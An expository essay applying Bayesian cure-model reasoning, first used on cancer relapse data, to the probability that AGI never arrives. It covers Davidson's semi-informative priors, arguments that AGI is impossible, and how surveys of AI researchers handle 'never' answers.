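| Beta(1, 1), flat | 50% | 16% | 25% | 41% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 28% | 33% | 43% |

The same 30 relapses can produce an estimate of 9% or 43%. Reporting only the middle cell, 25%, with its posterior interval would hide most of the uncertainty. With the sceptical prior and a falling hazard, the posterior mean is almost the same as the prior mean, so readers should see both means side by side.

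At least one prior in such a table should give meaningful probability to a cured share near zero, which the CheckMate 067 prior did not. If the analysis borrows from an earlier trial, the table should also show results for several values of a0, including zero. If the analysis uses expert opinion, the table should show the result without it. Analysts should choose these alternatives before seeing the data, since otherwise they can leave out the ones that give inconvenient results.

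It also helps to report predictions for dates that patients and later researchers will reach. In the two extreme cells, the cured shares are 9% and 43%, but the models predict that 50% and 46% of patients will be free of relapse at five years. With 100 patients, a second examination at year five could hardly distinguish the two. By year 20, the predictions are 20% and 43%.

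## How the absence of AGI so far changes the probability that it never arrives

A clinic that has seen 30 relapses among 100 patients can wait for more relapses or recruit more patients. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), there is only one subject, and it has not had the event. Let π be one person's probability, when AI research began, that AGI will never arrive. Let S_u(t) be the probability that AGI is still absent after t years, given that it eventually arrives.

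### The update for a single event

The formula for a censored patient's probability of being cured applies here too, because AGI is certain to be absent after t years if it is never going to arrive:

P(never | absent at t) = π / [π + (1 − π) S_u(t)]

Dividing by the probability that AGI is still coming gives the odds:

odds of never after t years = π/(1 − π) × 1/S_u(t)

S_u(t) is at most 1, so the absence of AGI so far can only raise the probability that it never arrives. The rise is larger for a person who more confidently expected AGI by now. For the probability to rise from 10% to 50%, the odds must rise ninefold, which requires S_u(t) = 1/9. This means the person must have thought that AGI, if it was coming at all, had an 89% chance of arriving by now. If they had expected it to take thousands of years, the first seventy years without it would barely change the probability.

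An analyst who is unsure about π may give it a prior distribution, as in a trial. With one subject, only the mean of that distribution matters, provided the arrival time does not depend on π. If the mean is m, the probability that AGI is absent at t is the average of π + (1 − π)S_u(t), which is m + (1 − m)S_u(t). The probability that AGI never arrives, given its absence at t, is therefore m/[m + (1 − m)S_u(t)]. Beta(1, 9) and the much narrower Beta(10, 90) both have a mean of 10%, so if S_u(t) is 0.5, both give 18%.

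The width of the prior would matter if π were the share of ambitious technologies that never arrive and the analyst wanted to predict whether the next one will. Then AGI's absence so far would raise the estimated share to 10.7% under Beta(1, 9) and 10.1% under Beta(10, 90). For AGI itself, an elicited distribution gives the same answer as its mean alone.

### Davidson's calculation

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a workshop at Dartmouth. Each year this person learns only how much effort and computing went into AI research and that AGI has not arrived.

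In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. The prior on p is a Beta distribution with two inputs. One is the chance of success in the first year, written 1/γ. The other is a number of "virtual successes", which controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the year after n failures is 1/(γ + n). Multiplying the chances of failure in the first n years gives

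S_u(n) = (γ − 1)/γ × γ/(γ + 1) × … × (γ + n − 2)/(γ + n − 1) = (γ − 1)/(γ − 1 + n)

This falls to zero as n grows, so under the model AGI will arrive eventually. Davidson therefore gave a separate initial weight to AGI being impossible: 10% in the central and high estimates and 20% in the low one. The central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Davidson first thought that revising such weights over the years was optional, but then found that fixed weights are inconsistent. Suppose a button has a 50% chance of never making a sound, and a 50% chance of making one at random on half of all presses. Someone who never revises these weights gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, and so gives three silent presses a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But the button already has a 50% chance of never making a sound, and three silent presses can't be less likely than that. With updating,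 three silent presses have a probability of 56%, and after them the probability that the button never makes a sound is 89%.

For AGI, Davidson counted 64 failed years by 2020. With a first-year chance of 1/100, S_u is 99/163, or 0.61, and an initial weight of 20% on never becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 99/163) = 0.29

Under Laplace's rule of succession, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, so the first-year chance is 1/2. S_u is then 1/65, and the same 20% prior probability that AGI never arrives rises to 94%. Davidson once gave this figure as 92%, which would fit about 45 trials. All the figures in the report's published table match 64 trials, but the table does not include Laplace's rule.

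| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of no AGI by 2020, if it is coming | Never, from 20% | Never, from 10% | AGI by 2036, with 20% initially on never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 88% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 47% | 5.9% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 15% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 12% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 21% | 11% | 1.2% |

Two people who both thought in 1956 that AGI had a 20% chance of being impossible could, after 64 years without AGI, put that chance at 21% and 94%. They would differ only because they had different expectations about how soon AGI would come if it was possible. The assumed latency distribution determined the estimated cured share in the cancer trials in the same way.

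Oddly, in the last column, the person most optimistic in 1956 about how fast AGI would arrive ends up with the lowest chance of AGI by 2036, because they conclude from the long wait that AGI is probably impossible. Davidson considered such large updates implausible and took them as a strong reason to keep the first-year chance below 1/20. This is a sensible check on a prior, but someone who chooses the prior partly to keep the update small can't then present the small update as a finding.

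A better reason to reject Laplace's rule is that it implies the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same criticism about unprecedented events in general.

The rule's result also depends on how one divides up time. A 20% prior probability that AGI never arrives rises to 99.5% with monthly trials, but to 64% with six decade-long trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem using a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if each trial is a decade, and 11/21 if each trial is a year. Davidson avoids this by choosing the trial length and the chance of success on the first trial together, so that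 a shorter trial has a proportionately smaller chance.

### Objections to treating years as trials

Davidson's basic model treats AI research as a series of identical attempts, but researchers build on earlier work. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet the model makes 1957 the most likely year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) adds that the assumption becomes less plausible the earlier one starts counting. If one starts in ancient times, because people were already trying to automate their work, the model gives an ancient year the same underlying chance as a modern one. Davidson deals with this by giving early years less weight, in line with world population or economic growth.

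Davidson gives three replies to the main objection. The first is to start the clock later, though the chance would then jump from zero. The second is to divide AGI into several tasks that must all be completed, or into steps that must come in order. Such models give very low chances in the early years, but after 20 to 50 years their yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's, if both start with the same chance of success within a century. The third is to drop the trials and treat the resulting distribution of arrival times as a direct statement of belief. Davidson argues that other reasonable distributions would change the answer for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

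The last reply is even stronger for the probability of never, because the update uses only one number from the model, S_u(64). If AGI consists of ten independent tasks, each with a first-year chance of 1/17 (Davidson's setting for roughly a one-in-four chance of finishing all ten within a century), S_u(64) is 0.89, which raises the probability of never from 20% to 22%. The single-task model with a first-year chance of 1/300 raises it to 23%. The fictional nature of the trials therefore hardly matters, but the chance of arrival by now is still a judgement.

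Most of the 64 years may also have been no test at all, if AGI could not have come before computers were fast enough. Davidson replies that nobody in 1956 could reasonably have been sure that the work would take more than 64 years. That is true for someone who has been isolated since 1956, but people today know more about how much computing AI systems need. One of Davidson's variants starts counting only when developers use enough computing to run a human brain for two weeks. The largest system of 2020 used about 300 times that amount. In that variant, a 20% probability that AGI never arrives rises only to 22%. In another, which counts every 1% increase in computing since 1956 as a trial, it rises to 50%.

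The models also don't fully separate "impossible" from "extremely slow". If a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the total years of research so far, trials become rare once the number of researchers stops growing. One such calculation, which assumes that growth stops in 2100 and puts no weight on impossibility, gives a 41% chance that AGI is still absent after 1.2 million years. Davidson also raised the weight on "impossible" to allow for AGI being so hard that a century of work would have almost no chance of producing it, so the 10% in the central estimate is not purely the probability that AGI never arrives.

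### Why no neutral prior settles the matter

In the mixture cure model, the usual candidate for a prior that favours no answer is a flat prior on the log-odds of π, but it does not avoid these judgements for AGI. With cancer patients, the observed events at least rule out a cured share of 1. With AGI there are no events, so the likelihood π + (1 − π)S_u(t) stays above zero at both ends, because it approaches S_u(t) as π goes to 0 and 1 as π goes to 1. The posterior therefore has infinite mass in both directions.

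Cutting the prior off at some large value doesn't help. If the log-odds are flat between −M and M, the mean of π is one half for every M, and only the mean matters. The same is true of a normal prior centred on zero, however wide. An analyst who uses either prior has assumed a 50% chance that AGI never arrives, which becomes 62% if S_u(t) is 0.61. Cut-offs at −10 and 20 would make the initial chance two thirds.

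In the promotion-time model, a flat prior on log θ also fails whenever there are no events, because it puts infinite posterior mass at the end where AGI never arrives. A very wide normal prior on log θ is proper, but it makes it almost certain that AGI will never arrive once any period with a real chance of arrival has passed without it.

A third approach drops π and assumes that AGI arrives at a constant unknown hazard h per year. Sevilla and Erdil derive the prior density 1/h by requiring that the answer not depend on the unit of time. After T years without an event, the posterior is proportional to e^(−hT)/h, which has infinite area near h = 0. Putting zero events into their general formula gives a 100% chance of no event in any future period, a result they call absurd. With yearly trials, the Haldane prior on the chance of success has the same fault if every trial has failed, as the encyclopedia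 article *Rule of succession* notes.

Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to add one virtual success, which is equivalent to a flat prior on h. After T years without AGI, the chance that it doesn't arrive in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T). If T is 70, AGI has a 12.5% chance of arriving in the next ten years. They warn that the virtual success makes low rates unlikely by assumption, so the rule works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

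The problem is worse for the question of whether AGI will ever arrive, because 1/(1 + t/T) goes to zero as t grows, which makes eventual arrival certain. The same happens with any proper Gamma prior on h. If its parameters are a and b, the chance of no AGI in the next t years is [(b + T)/(b + T + t)]^a, which also goes to zero. Under a constant hazard, AGI never arrives only if h is exactly zero. A continuous distribution gives that value no probability, so the probability that AGI never arrives stays at zero however long we wait. With a = 0.01 and b = 1, the model gives a 97% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, but still a 100% chance that it will arrive eventually.

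In this model, the probability that AGI never arrives is positive only if the analyst assigns a positive prior probability to h = 0 exactly. That prior probability is π, the number the neutral prior was supposed to supply.

### Evidence of progress and of obstacles

Waiting is only one kind of evidence. Any observation E changes the odds of never by the same rule:

new odds = old odds × P(E | never) / P(E | AGI is coming)

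Evidence multiplies the odds that AGI never arrives by a ratio: the probability of that evidence if AGI never arrives, divided by its probability if AGI eventually does. When the evidence is only that AGI has not arrived by time t, the ratio is 1/S_u(t), where S_u(t) is the probability of no arrival by t if AGI eventually arrives. For a sign of progress, the ratio is below 1. For example, a new result that is four times as likely if AGI is coming lowers the probability that it never arrives from 29% to 9%. Davidson deliberately left such evidence out and listed what a reader should add afterwards, including the abilities of current systems, expert surveys, estimates of the computing AGI needs, and economic trends.

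Most items on that list are better evidence about when AGI will come than about whether it will. Evidence that AGI will take longer can even lower the probability that it never comes. Suppose someone learns that AGI was always a harder problem than people thought, so the first-year chance should have been 1/1,000 instead of 1/100. If the initial 20% on never stays the same, the probability of never after 64 years falls from 29% to 21%, because a long wait is now less surprising even if AGI will eventually arrive. Only an obstacle that might be permanent directly raises the probability of never.

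Some philosophers have argued that there are permanent obstacles to AGI. In the best-known arguments, Lucas and Penrose start from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and conclude that human minds can do something no machine can. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) also draws on Gödel's results but explicitly does not try to show a gap between humans and AI systems.

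Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they argue, comes from a complex system whose behaviour no obtainable model can capture, so no computer can reproduce it. The formal part of their argument concerns non-ergodic processes, in which the average over time in one history differs from the average over many histories. In their example, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. They claim that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a much deeper way, so training data can never represent the situations an AI system will meet.

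A common reply is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the simulation would need the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. That is a good argument against copying a brain, but AGI only needs to perform the tasks, and they don't show that this requires a full model of a human being. The statistical step in their argument is also too weak. If new situations differ from the training data, good results in training don't guarantee good results later, but that doesn't prove the system will fail.

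Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the benchmarks behind claims of progress. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit also found that models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such failures weaken the case for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible. High scores on a contaminated benchmark have a likelihood ratio close to 1, since they would be likely whether or not AGI ever arrives.

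Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on material absent from their training data, and this prediction can be tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI systems in unfamiliar environments, where they must work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. These scores count against the prediction and so lower the probability that AGI never arrives. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the test environments are far simpler than human life, which would make the reduction smaller.

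A reader who finds their argument unconvincing may still give it some chance of being right, say 3%. That reader's probability that AGI never arrives should then be at least 3%, regardless of how much time has passed without it. It should be somewhat higher if AGI could be possible but still never arrive, for example because governments permanently ban it or a catastrophe ends research.

### Whether the event has already happened

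All of this assumes that AGI is still absent, which in late 2026 depends on the definition. Musser reported in September, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that OpenAI thought AGI might have arrived or be imminent with the release of Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

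By some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Under that definition, the probability that AGI never arrives is zero. Other researchers whom Musser interviewed disagree. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, finds that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data and use much less computing power.

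*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" does not define a formal property, because people differ too much to serve as a single standard and each person's competence depends on the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. A forecaster can still define a usable event by naming the tasks, the people to compare against and the cost. Otherwise, two people who give different probabilities that AGI never arrives may be talking about different events.

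Davidson's definition of AGI is demanding: it requires AI that can do virtually every cognitive task at no more than human cost. Someone who thinks such AI still doesn't exist can extend the calculation to 2026. With 70 years without AGI and a first-year chance of 1/100, the initial 20% probability that AGI never arrives rises to 30%, compared with 29% in 2020. The difference is small, even though AI changed enormously in those six years, because the model takes into account only the number of years without AGI.

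Recent progress means that further years without AGI would be stronger evidence that it will never arrive. Suppose someone now puts the probability of never at 5% and thinks that AGI, if it is coming, has a 90% chance of arriving by 2036. If it hasn't arrived by then and nothing else has changed, the odds of never will rise tenfold and the probability will be 34%. For someone who expects only a 30% chance of arrival by 2036, the same absence would raise the probability of never to 7%.

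## What surveys have asked about AGI never arriving, and how to ask it

The update in the previous section requires a starting probability, and surveys of AI researchers are an obvious source. Most of these surveys ask only when AGI will arrive. When respondents answered "never" anyway, those running the survey either dropped the answer or replaced it with a very late date.

### A box marked "never"

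For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and give the years by which they thought such a machine would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. For each probability, they could pick a year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

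| Probability of arrival | Median year | Ticked "never" | Probability of never that a tick implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) | Above 90% |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) | Above 50% |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) | Above 10% |

The last column follows from the question. Anyone whose probability of arrival stays below 90% however far ahead they look must put more than 10% on never. So most of the 28 people in the bottom row still thought the machine would probably arrive. If all 170 answered and read the question this way, their average probability of never was between 4% and 18%.

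Müller and Bostrom left the "never" ticks out of their medians and means. Counting each tick as later than any year would barely change the median for the 50% date, moving it to the 52nd percentile of the years people gave. For the 90% date, it would move the median to the 60th percentile, so the reported median of 2075 is too early for the group as a whole. The mean can't include the ticks, because a single "never" would make it infinite.

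Answers to another question in the same questionnaire are hard to reconcile with these. Asked which research approaches might contribute most, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should have ticked "never" for all three dates, but only two people, about a fifteenth as many, ticked it for the 10% date. The "No method" option is worded less precisely than "never", and perhaps some who ticked it meant that no single method would be enough.

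Müller and Bostrom also published results from older polls. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". 41% chose "never", and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". On the same day, only 21% said that we would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% said the same of its architecture. Six years later, 4.1% answered "never", but that question set an easier test, "most professions", and the audience was different, so the fall from 41% doesn't show a change of opinion. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, the last option was "more than 50 years", which combines late arrival with never.

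### Fitted curves that must reach 100%

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two surveys by the research group AI Impacts, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Respondents forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half estimated how many years it would take for the probability of this event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

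Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the form expected a number of years. The researchers replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years in the 2023 survey and with the largest number any other respondent had given in the 2022 survey. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average crossed 50% at 2047 for the 2023 survey and at 2060 for the 2022 survey.

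This is better than dropping the answers. Someone who writes "never" three times gets a curve that stays near zero for millions of years, which correctly lowers the average. But every gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent a person who thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving and a 40% chance of never arriving. Suppose this person answers 26%, 37% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma distribution with shape 0.5 passes through all three points, but it gives 71% by year 100, 87% by year 200 and 99.9% by year 1,000, although the person would never go above 60%. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had no way to say "never".

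Grace and colleagues found that the value they substituted for "never" made no difference to their analysis. This is plausible for the 2047 estimate, which was only 24 years away. The finding is less reassuring for their other main question, about machines that could do every human occupation, where the average curve crossed 50% in 2116. The fixed-year questions usually stopped at 50 years, so the curve beyond 2073 comes largely from the assumption that the event must eventually happen.

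The answer format also affected the estimates. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. If the format can double the estimated wait, we can't trust any single wording of the harder question of whether AGI will ever arrive.

### Asking whether and when separately

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). It asked for the probability that AGI would exist before 2100 and, separately, for the year it would arrive if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for both groups. Assuming arrival this century, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25%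 chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The answers are medians across different people, so the products don't describe any particular expert. On these figures, AGI will probably not have arrived by 2050, and the overall median falls some years later. Yet the institute's own heading for the result contains the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* went further, summarising an analysis of about 8,600 predictions by calling AGI "a matter of when, not if". Predicted dates can't support that conclusion by themselves, because people who expect AGI never to arrive have no date to give.

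The other 20% is an upper bound on the probability that AGI never arrives, since it also covers arrival after 2100. The share still event-free when a trial ends bounds the cured share in the same way. If an expert thinks that AGI, if absent in 2100, would still have an even chance of arriving later, their probability that it never arrives is 10%. The bound is also loose because the institute counts AGI as having arrived only if more than half of its panel agree that an AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system could exist without the panel agreeing that it does.

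An earlier tournament by the institute, which Hadshar describes, ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 1%, 20.5% and 75%, and the experts' were 3%, 45.5% and 85%. The 2100 medians imply that the probability of AGI never arriving is at most 25% for the superforecasters and 15% for the experts.

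The tournament also asked when a system would first pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test. The superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a 95th percentile of 2120, which leaves at most 5% for never. The four tests may be easier than convincing Bostrom, which could explain part of the difference. But requiring a 95th-percentile date also makes people commit to a low probability of never, whether or not they have thought about it.

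A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply. The median probabilities for 2070 were 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts, well below the tournament's medians for 2050, so changing the definition affected the answers more than adding 20 years did.

### A forecast that assumes no slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has recently forecast much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

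Three members of the group, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), had explained the condition in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that they had not been clear about whether earlier forecasts allowed for government intervention. From then on, they would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

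That is a reasonable choice, but a reader who wants to know what will happen has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a slowdown has a one-in-five chance of pushing the event past 2027, the range of 35–65% becomes 28–52%. The forecast also leaves out the outcome that the November post calls for, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

A slowdown changes when AGI arrives much more than it changes the probability that AGI never arrives, because only a permanent ban prevents it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

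### What "never" can mean

A person who says that AGI will never arrive may have any of four outcomes in mind:

- AGI is impossible, as Landgrebe and Smith argue.
- AGI is possible, but nobody ever builds it, perhaps because it costs too much or because narrower systems are good enough.
- Governments or companies prevent it permanently.
- A catastrophe ends the research first.

The surveys count different outcomes.

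| Question | Impossible | Never built | Prevented by policy | Catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Grace and colleagues, all tasks | Yes | Mostly no | Unclear | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

The first two surveys assume no major disruption to science, which rules out catastrophe but may or may not rule out a worldwide ban on AI research. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that developers could build but don't would mostly count as having arrived. They included the assumption of no disruption only in their question about all tasks. Their question about all occupations produced a date about 70 years later, though they don't know what caused the gap.

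These differences can be large even for one person. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance that AGI arrives, 5% that it is impossible, 5% that nobody builds it, 5% that a permanent ban prevents it and 10% that a catastrophe comes first. With no conditions, the probability of never is 25%. If the question rules out catastrophe, it is 15/90, or 17%. If the question also rules out a ban, it is 10/85, or 12%. If the question keeps both conditions but asks only whether AGI is feasible, the probability that it is not is 5/85, or 6%. All four answers follow from the same beliefs, but a reader who saw only the numbers might take them for four different opinions.

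### How the probability of never moves the median

Let p be a person's present probability of never, and let F_u(t) be the probability that AGI arrives by year t if it ever does. The overall probability of arrival by t is (1 − p)F_u(t). The overall median is the year in which this reaches one half, so

F_u(t) = 0.5/(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 the right-hand side is 0.71, so the overall median is the 71st percentile of the dates given arrival. Once p exceeds 0.5 the right-hand side is above 1, so there is no median date. For the 10% and 90% dates, the right-hand side becomes 0.1/(1 − p) and 0.9/(1 − p).

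For example, suppose that if AGI arrives, the number of years from 2026 until it does follows a log-normal distribution, with a median arrival date of 2050 and an upper quartile of 2065. These dates are close to the 2026 experts' answers.

| Probability of never | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2036 | 2050 | 2086 |
| 5% | 2036 | 2051 | 2103 |
| 10% | 2036 | 2053 | None |
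| 20% | 2036 | 2056 | None |
| 30% | 2037 | 2062 | None |
| 40% | 2038 | 2074 | None |
| 60% | 2041 | None | None |

Raising p, the probability that AGI never arrives, barely moves the 10% date, so people who disagree strongly about p can still agree about the risk of early arrival. The median moves by only six years as p rises from zero to 20%, then by 18 more as p rises to 40%. Once p reaches 10%, there is no 90% date, which explains why so many more of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for that date than for the others.

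When a survey has a horizon, as the institute's did, the formula also works with "not by 2100" in place of "never" and the distribution of arrival dates, given arrival by 2100, in place of F_u. If the overall median is before 2100, it doesn't depend on how the remaining 20% is split between arrival after 2100 and never.

### A better set of questions

A survey that wanted usable answers about never could ask each respondent the following, after defining the event and saying who will judge whether it has happened:

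1. What is the probability that the event ever happens, with no conditions about policy or disasters?
2. How does the rest divide among the four outcomes above, and what is the main reason for the largest share?
3. If the event does happen, by what year is there a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that it has?
4. What is the probability that it has happened by 2030, 2050, 2100 and 2200?

The questions overlap deliberately so that the interviewer can catch inconsistent answers. Someone who puts 10% on never and gives 2050 as the median year if AGI does arrive implies a 45% chance by 2050. If they then answer 60% to the last question for 2050, the interviewer can point out the conflict and ask which answer they want to change. Asking for years and asking for probabilities produced very different answers in the AI Impacts surveys, so a random half of the respondents should get the last question before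 the third.

Asking about fixed dates also lets people check the answers for 2030 later, as they can with doctors' estimates of survival at a stated year. The answer for 2200 gives a tighter upper bound on the probability that AGI never arrives than the answer for 2100 does.

Forecasters' reasons for thinking AGI may never arrive matter because different evidence bears on each one. A new treaty is evidence only about whether AGI will be prevented, and a new benchmark result only about whether it is possible. The 2022 tournament had teams write down their arguments, and one team noted that wars might halt progress but could also speed it up through an arms race. A probability alone would not have shown that war could have either effect.

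The report should state how many people answered "never" to each question and give the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for several values of p, as in the table above. It should also keep each person's answers together, because averaging p and the dates separately loses any link between them. People who doubt that AGI will arrive may also expect it late if it does.

### Whether to ask about "never" at all

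A serious argument against asking whether AGI will never arrive is that nobody can score a forecast of "never" as correct, because AGI could always arrive the following year. Forecasters therefore get no feedback and have little reason to be careful. Another argument is that most decisions about AI concern the next few decades, for which probabilities at fixed dates are enough.

People are also poor at stating small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment that asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people replied in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they replied in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues cite the same experiment and suggest that AI researchers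 may be less easily swayed. Estimates of the chance that AGI never arrives could be just as unstable, especially among people who consider that chance tiny.

Even if a survey doesn't ask whether AGI will ever arrive, its results still depend on a value for p, the probability that it never does. Fitting a gamma curve sets p to zero, and so does reading a median that is conditional on arrival as an unconditional forecast. A rough but explicit estimate of p is better than an assumption of zero that few readers will notice.

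The instability is also likely to be worst when p is small, where it affects the median least. Changing p from 1 in 15 million to 5% moves the median in the table by one year. The median moves a lot only when p is above about 20%, and people should find it easier to tell 20% from 40% than to tell one tiny probability from another. The 90% date is more sensitive to p, and a survey that can't establish whether p is below 10% should not publish one.

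Fixed-date questions reduce the scoring problem but don't fully solve it. If a forecaster does badly on 2030, that is some reason to doubt their forecast for 2100, but doing well on 2030 is only a little reason to trust their probability that AGI never arrives. Reports should therefore give the fixed-date probabilities the most prominence, and give p as a range with the reasons for it.
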